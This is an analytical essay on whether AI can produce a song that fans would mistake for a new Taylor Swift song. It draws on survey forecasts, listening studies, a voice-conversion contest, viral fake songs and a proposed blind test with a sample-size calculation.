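In February 2023, Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, reviewed all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and marked the Taylor Swift song as not achieved (Levermore 2023). Feasibility can't be observed directly, so he checked whether labs had publicly done each task. The survey's definition of feasible allowed for a year of work, so he compared what labs had shown after 6.5 years with what respondents had expected to be feasible after 5.5. "Not achieved" therefore meant that, as far as he could tell, nobody had publicly produced such a song. He acknowledged that his count of ten achieved tasks was probably too low, partly because labs may have done some tasks privately.

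Levermore then graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability forecasters gave for each task and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good. Their score got worse when he multiplied or divided all their predicted waiting times by 1.5.

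Levermore's decision to mark the song as not achieved improved the respondents' score. For the probability at 5.5 years, he used the last figure stated in the median forecast, which was 10% at year five. The song therefore added (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. If he had marked it as achieved, it would have added (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the average over 32 tasks would have risen to about 0.235. That would have removed more than half of the respondents' lead over someone who always said 50%. Levermore warned that his verdicts were somewhat subjective, and gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved.

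### Whether AI songs sound human-made

The largest recent listening study tested whether people can tell AI-generated songs from human-made ones. Deezer (2025), a French streaming service that promotes its own AI detection tool, had the polling firm Ipsos play two fully AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants had to judge whether each track was fully AI-generated, and 97% failed.

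The 97% figure depends heavily on the scoring. O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge, that a pass required three correct answers. People who got two right therefore still counted among the 97%. If everyone had tossed a coin for each track, 12.5% would have passed (½ × ½ × ½). Only 3% did, and in a sample of 9,000 that gap is far too large to be chance.

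People who couldn't hear a difference would score close to chance. A score far below that means something in the tracks must have led them towards wrong answers, unless the form let many of them avoid giving a definite answer. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. 43% of their answers were correct, and only one person got all three right. Several said one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it real.

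The human track may have misled people too. All three tracks were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Production that old could easily sound strange to someone listening for signs of AI. The Independent described the task as picking out the human song, which someone guessing at random would do a third of the time, but Deezer said people judged each track.

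*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller but more informative experiment. The researchers paired Suno songs that users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists, and asked listeners which was AI-generated. They kept the answers of 308 people who had recognized Beethoven's Fifth in a check question and knew none of the other songs. When the pairs were random, listeners who chose one of the two songs were right 53% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which people said "both" or "neither", or couldn't decide.

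A Taylor Swift test would use similar pairs, since the imitation should share the original's genre, voice and production, so the 53% result doesn't apply to it. Similar songs are probably easier to judge because fewer musical differences distract from the flaws. More than ten years of playing an instrument also multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5 in the main statistical model, so experienced listeners may do even better. However, the AI songs tested were whatever Suno's users chose to post, while a lab trying to pass the test would submit its best work.

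Results can also depend on the version of the generator. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners compared songs blind and rated the output of some generators as more realistic than human-made music. Udio songs in the paper's own collection scored 206 points higher than Udio songs from another benchmark. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 77% of direct comparisons. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) warns that the results of such tests also depend on the choice of songs and on listeners' expertise.

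### Whether they sound like a particular artist

A song can pass as human-made without resembling anyone in particular. The best evidence on resemblance comes from a research contest in which teams alter recordings of singing. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how crowd workers rated the altered recordings in comparison with real ones. Five systems were statistically indistinguishable from real recordings on the singer's identity, but none matched real recordings on singing style or naturalness. The best system scored about 70% on style, against 90% for real singing. On naturalness, the five systems scored about 3.7 out of 5, against 3.9.

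The systems had most trouble with breathy singing, vibrato and slides between notes. Dedicated fans might notice these details, since they would know Swift's singing far better than a crowd worker knows a stranger's. The contest also gave each system a human performance to start from, so it tested only the voice. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) describes cloned singing as "virtually indistinguishable from authentic recordings", but this description introduces a method for identifying cloned singers and is not the result of a listening test.

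Complete songs can also resemble a named artist. *The Artist is Present* (2025) reports that when prompted with descriptive tags but not the artist's name, Udio produced vocals that the researcher judged very close to Bon Iver's. Other researchers measure imitation by computer. One study, cited in *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), compared generated songs with a reference track using audio embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a recording. A close match on such a measure doesn't guarantee that a fan would be fooled.

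One test used Swift's music, but listeners rated the songs' appeal and were not asked which were really hers. For Stephen Arnold Music's *Human vs. Machine, Round 2*, a marketing company wrote briefs based on five of her hits, used Suno to turn them into songs, and made a second version of each with a Swift-like voice. More than 200 Americans rated all fifteen tracks. Swift's originals won three of the five comparisons and lost two, and the imitation voice usually made the AI songs less popular.

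### Fakes in circulation

Some people have believed that fake Swift songs were real. In February 2024, a supposedly leaked song about Travis Kelce shocked fans on TikTok until they learned it was an AI-made prank, according to The Daily Dot's *'HIS FACE I CANT'* (2024). In 2025, an album called *Silent Algorithms* appeared on the streaming service Tidal under Swift's name. It may have been AI-made, but ComingSoon's *Why Fans Think Taylor Swift's Silent Algorithms Album Is Real* notes that some listeners said the voice wasn't hers.

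Opinions were split in the same way over a fake Eminem track in September 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*, found YouTube commenters congratulating the rapper on it, but thought the beat was low-quality and the vocals were "plasticky".

In all these cases, a name or a story had indicated whose song people were hearing. Bonk (2026) reports in *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* that a distribution loophole even lets scammers add songs to real artists' profiles. The comments under a fake are also a biased sample, since listeners who notice the trick may leave without commenting. Careful listeners can still check for the telltale signs in vocals, lyrics and instruments that Peachey (2026) lists in *AI music can be difficult to detect*, a November guide.

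An AI imitation has also aired on the radio. The OECD's *AI-Generated Song Clones Artists' Voices and Plagiarizes Taylor Swift in Brazil* (2026) describes a Portuguese version of a Swift song in the cloned voices of two Brazilian singers, Luísa Sonza and Dilsinho. It is a cover, so it doesn't meet the milestone, however good the voices were.

AI songs on the charts are evidence only about the Top 40 milestone. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) and Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* both cover such songs. They may not meet even that milestone, since a song can lead a specialist chart without reaching the US Top 40.

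### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test whether AI has reached the milestone if Swift's label lent them some unreleased songs. Each fan would hear one of these songs and an AI imitation, in random order and at the same volume, and pick the real one. The real songs would have to be unreleased because fans would recognize released ones. If the imitations were indistinguishable, fans would be right half the time.

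Testing fans with pairs of songs keeps general suspicion from looking like skill. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged speech recordings. They recognized 71% of the fakes, about the same as participants in a 2021 study, but only 64% of the genuine recordings, compared with 73% in the earlier study. If fans judged songs one at a time, someone who called everything fake would catch every imitation, but that habit doesn't help when exactly one of two songs is real.

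The number of trials depends on how small an advantage matters. Suppose the researchers want to distinguish guessing from 60% accuracy, with a 5% risk of mistaking guessers for skilled listeners and an 80% chance of detecting real skill. The standard formula gives

n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153.

About 150 independent trials would therefore be enough, and the AI would fail if fans picked the real song in 86 or more of them. A pass would not prove that the songs were indistinguishable, since fans with 60% accuracy would still pick the real song fewer than 86 times in a little over a fifth of such tests. Detecting 55% accuracy would take about 620 trials.

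A test with 150 fans would need more than one pair of songs. If they all judged the same pair, their answers would show how well people can tell those two songs apart, but the imitation might be unusually good, or the real song might have unusually heavy vocal effects. Suppose accuracy varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The estimate of overall accuracy would then have a standard error of about 15 points with 150 answers about one pair, 6 points with the answers spread over ten pairs, and 4 points with 150 different pairs. One album has too few songs for this, so a good test would probably need several artists.

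*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people with at least 11 years of musical education compared a piece by Beethoven with a machine's imitation. Nine identified the real one, nine chose the imitation and two were unsure. The paper treats this as strong evidence that even experts can't tell them apart. But 18 answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 74% for that pair, and the result may not hold for other pairs.

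### A question with stricter rules

Forecasters have answered a question about AI singing that did come with rules, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed* (2023). It appeared on the initiative's INFER forecasting site in June 2023. Two months earlier, "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-made imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, had been streamed 600,000 times on Spotify before it disappeared from the service.

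The question was whether a new song with AI-generated vocals would pass 10 million Spotify streams before June 2024. AI had to perform the main vocals or appear in the credits as an artist. A song counted if an AI filter had altered a human singer's voice, but not if AI wrote it and humans sang it. In August, the organizers added that streams on other platforms didn't count.

The answer was yes because of "Welcome to My World" by the K-pop group Aespa, which had more than 26 million streams by September 2023. The song features Naevis, a virtual singer whom the group's label describes as an AI artist. The final crowd forecast was 71%. Although the rules were detailed, the organizers had to investigate how the song was made, and they apologized for the delay.

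Naevis was a virtual guest on a real group's record, which is very different from a fake Drake song, and no listener had to mistake Naevis for anyone else. The result may not be what people had in mind, but anyone who disputes it can point to a specific rule. The Taylor Swift question is closer to what people want to know about imitation, but it has no such rules.

### Which readings AI has met

| Reading of the milestone | Met by December 2026? |
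|---|---|
| Ordinary listeners can't tell an unfamiliar AI song from a randomly chosen human one | Yes, but the question asks for more |
| Some people believe that an AI song is a new one by the artist when a post or title tells them so | Yes, for Swift by February 2024 |
| A cloned voice matches the singer's identity, with a human performance underneath | Yes, in a 2025 research contest |
| A top lab could, within a year and with human help, make one song that gets past fans in a blind test | Probably, but nobody has shown it |
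| AI working alone can repeatedly get past fans in blind tests, with voice, lyrics and production all matching | Not shown |

The fourth reading is closest to the survey's wording, which asks for a single song, doesn't forbid human help and requires only feasibility. The contest teams had about two months to develop their systems in 2025, and some already matched a singer's identity. A rich lab would have up to a year, could hire songwriters and producers, and could discard hundreds of failures before submitting one song. The flaws that listeners still heard in late 2026 make it doubtful that AI has met the last reading, but they come mostly from songs made cheaply and uploaded without such effort.
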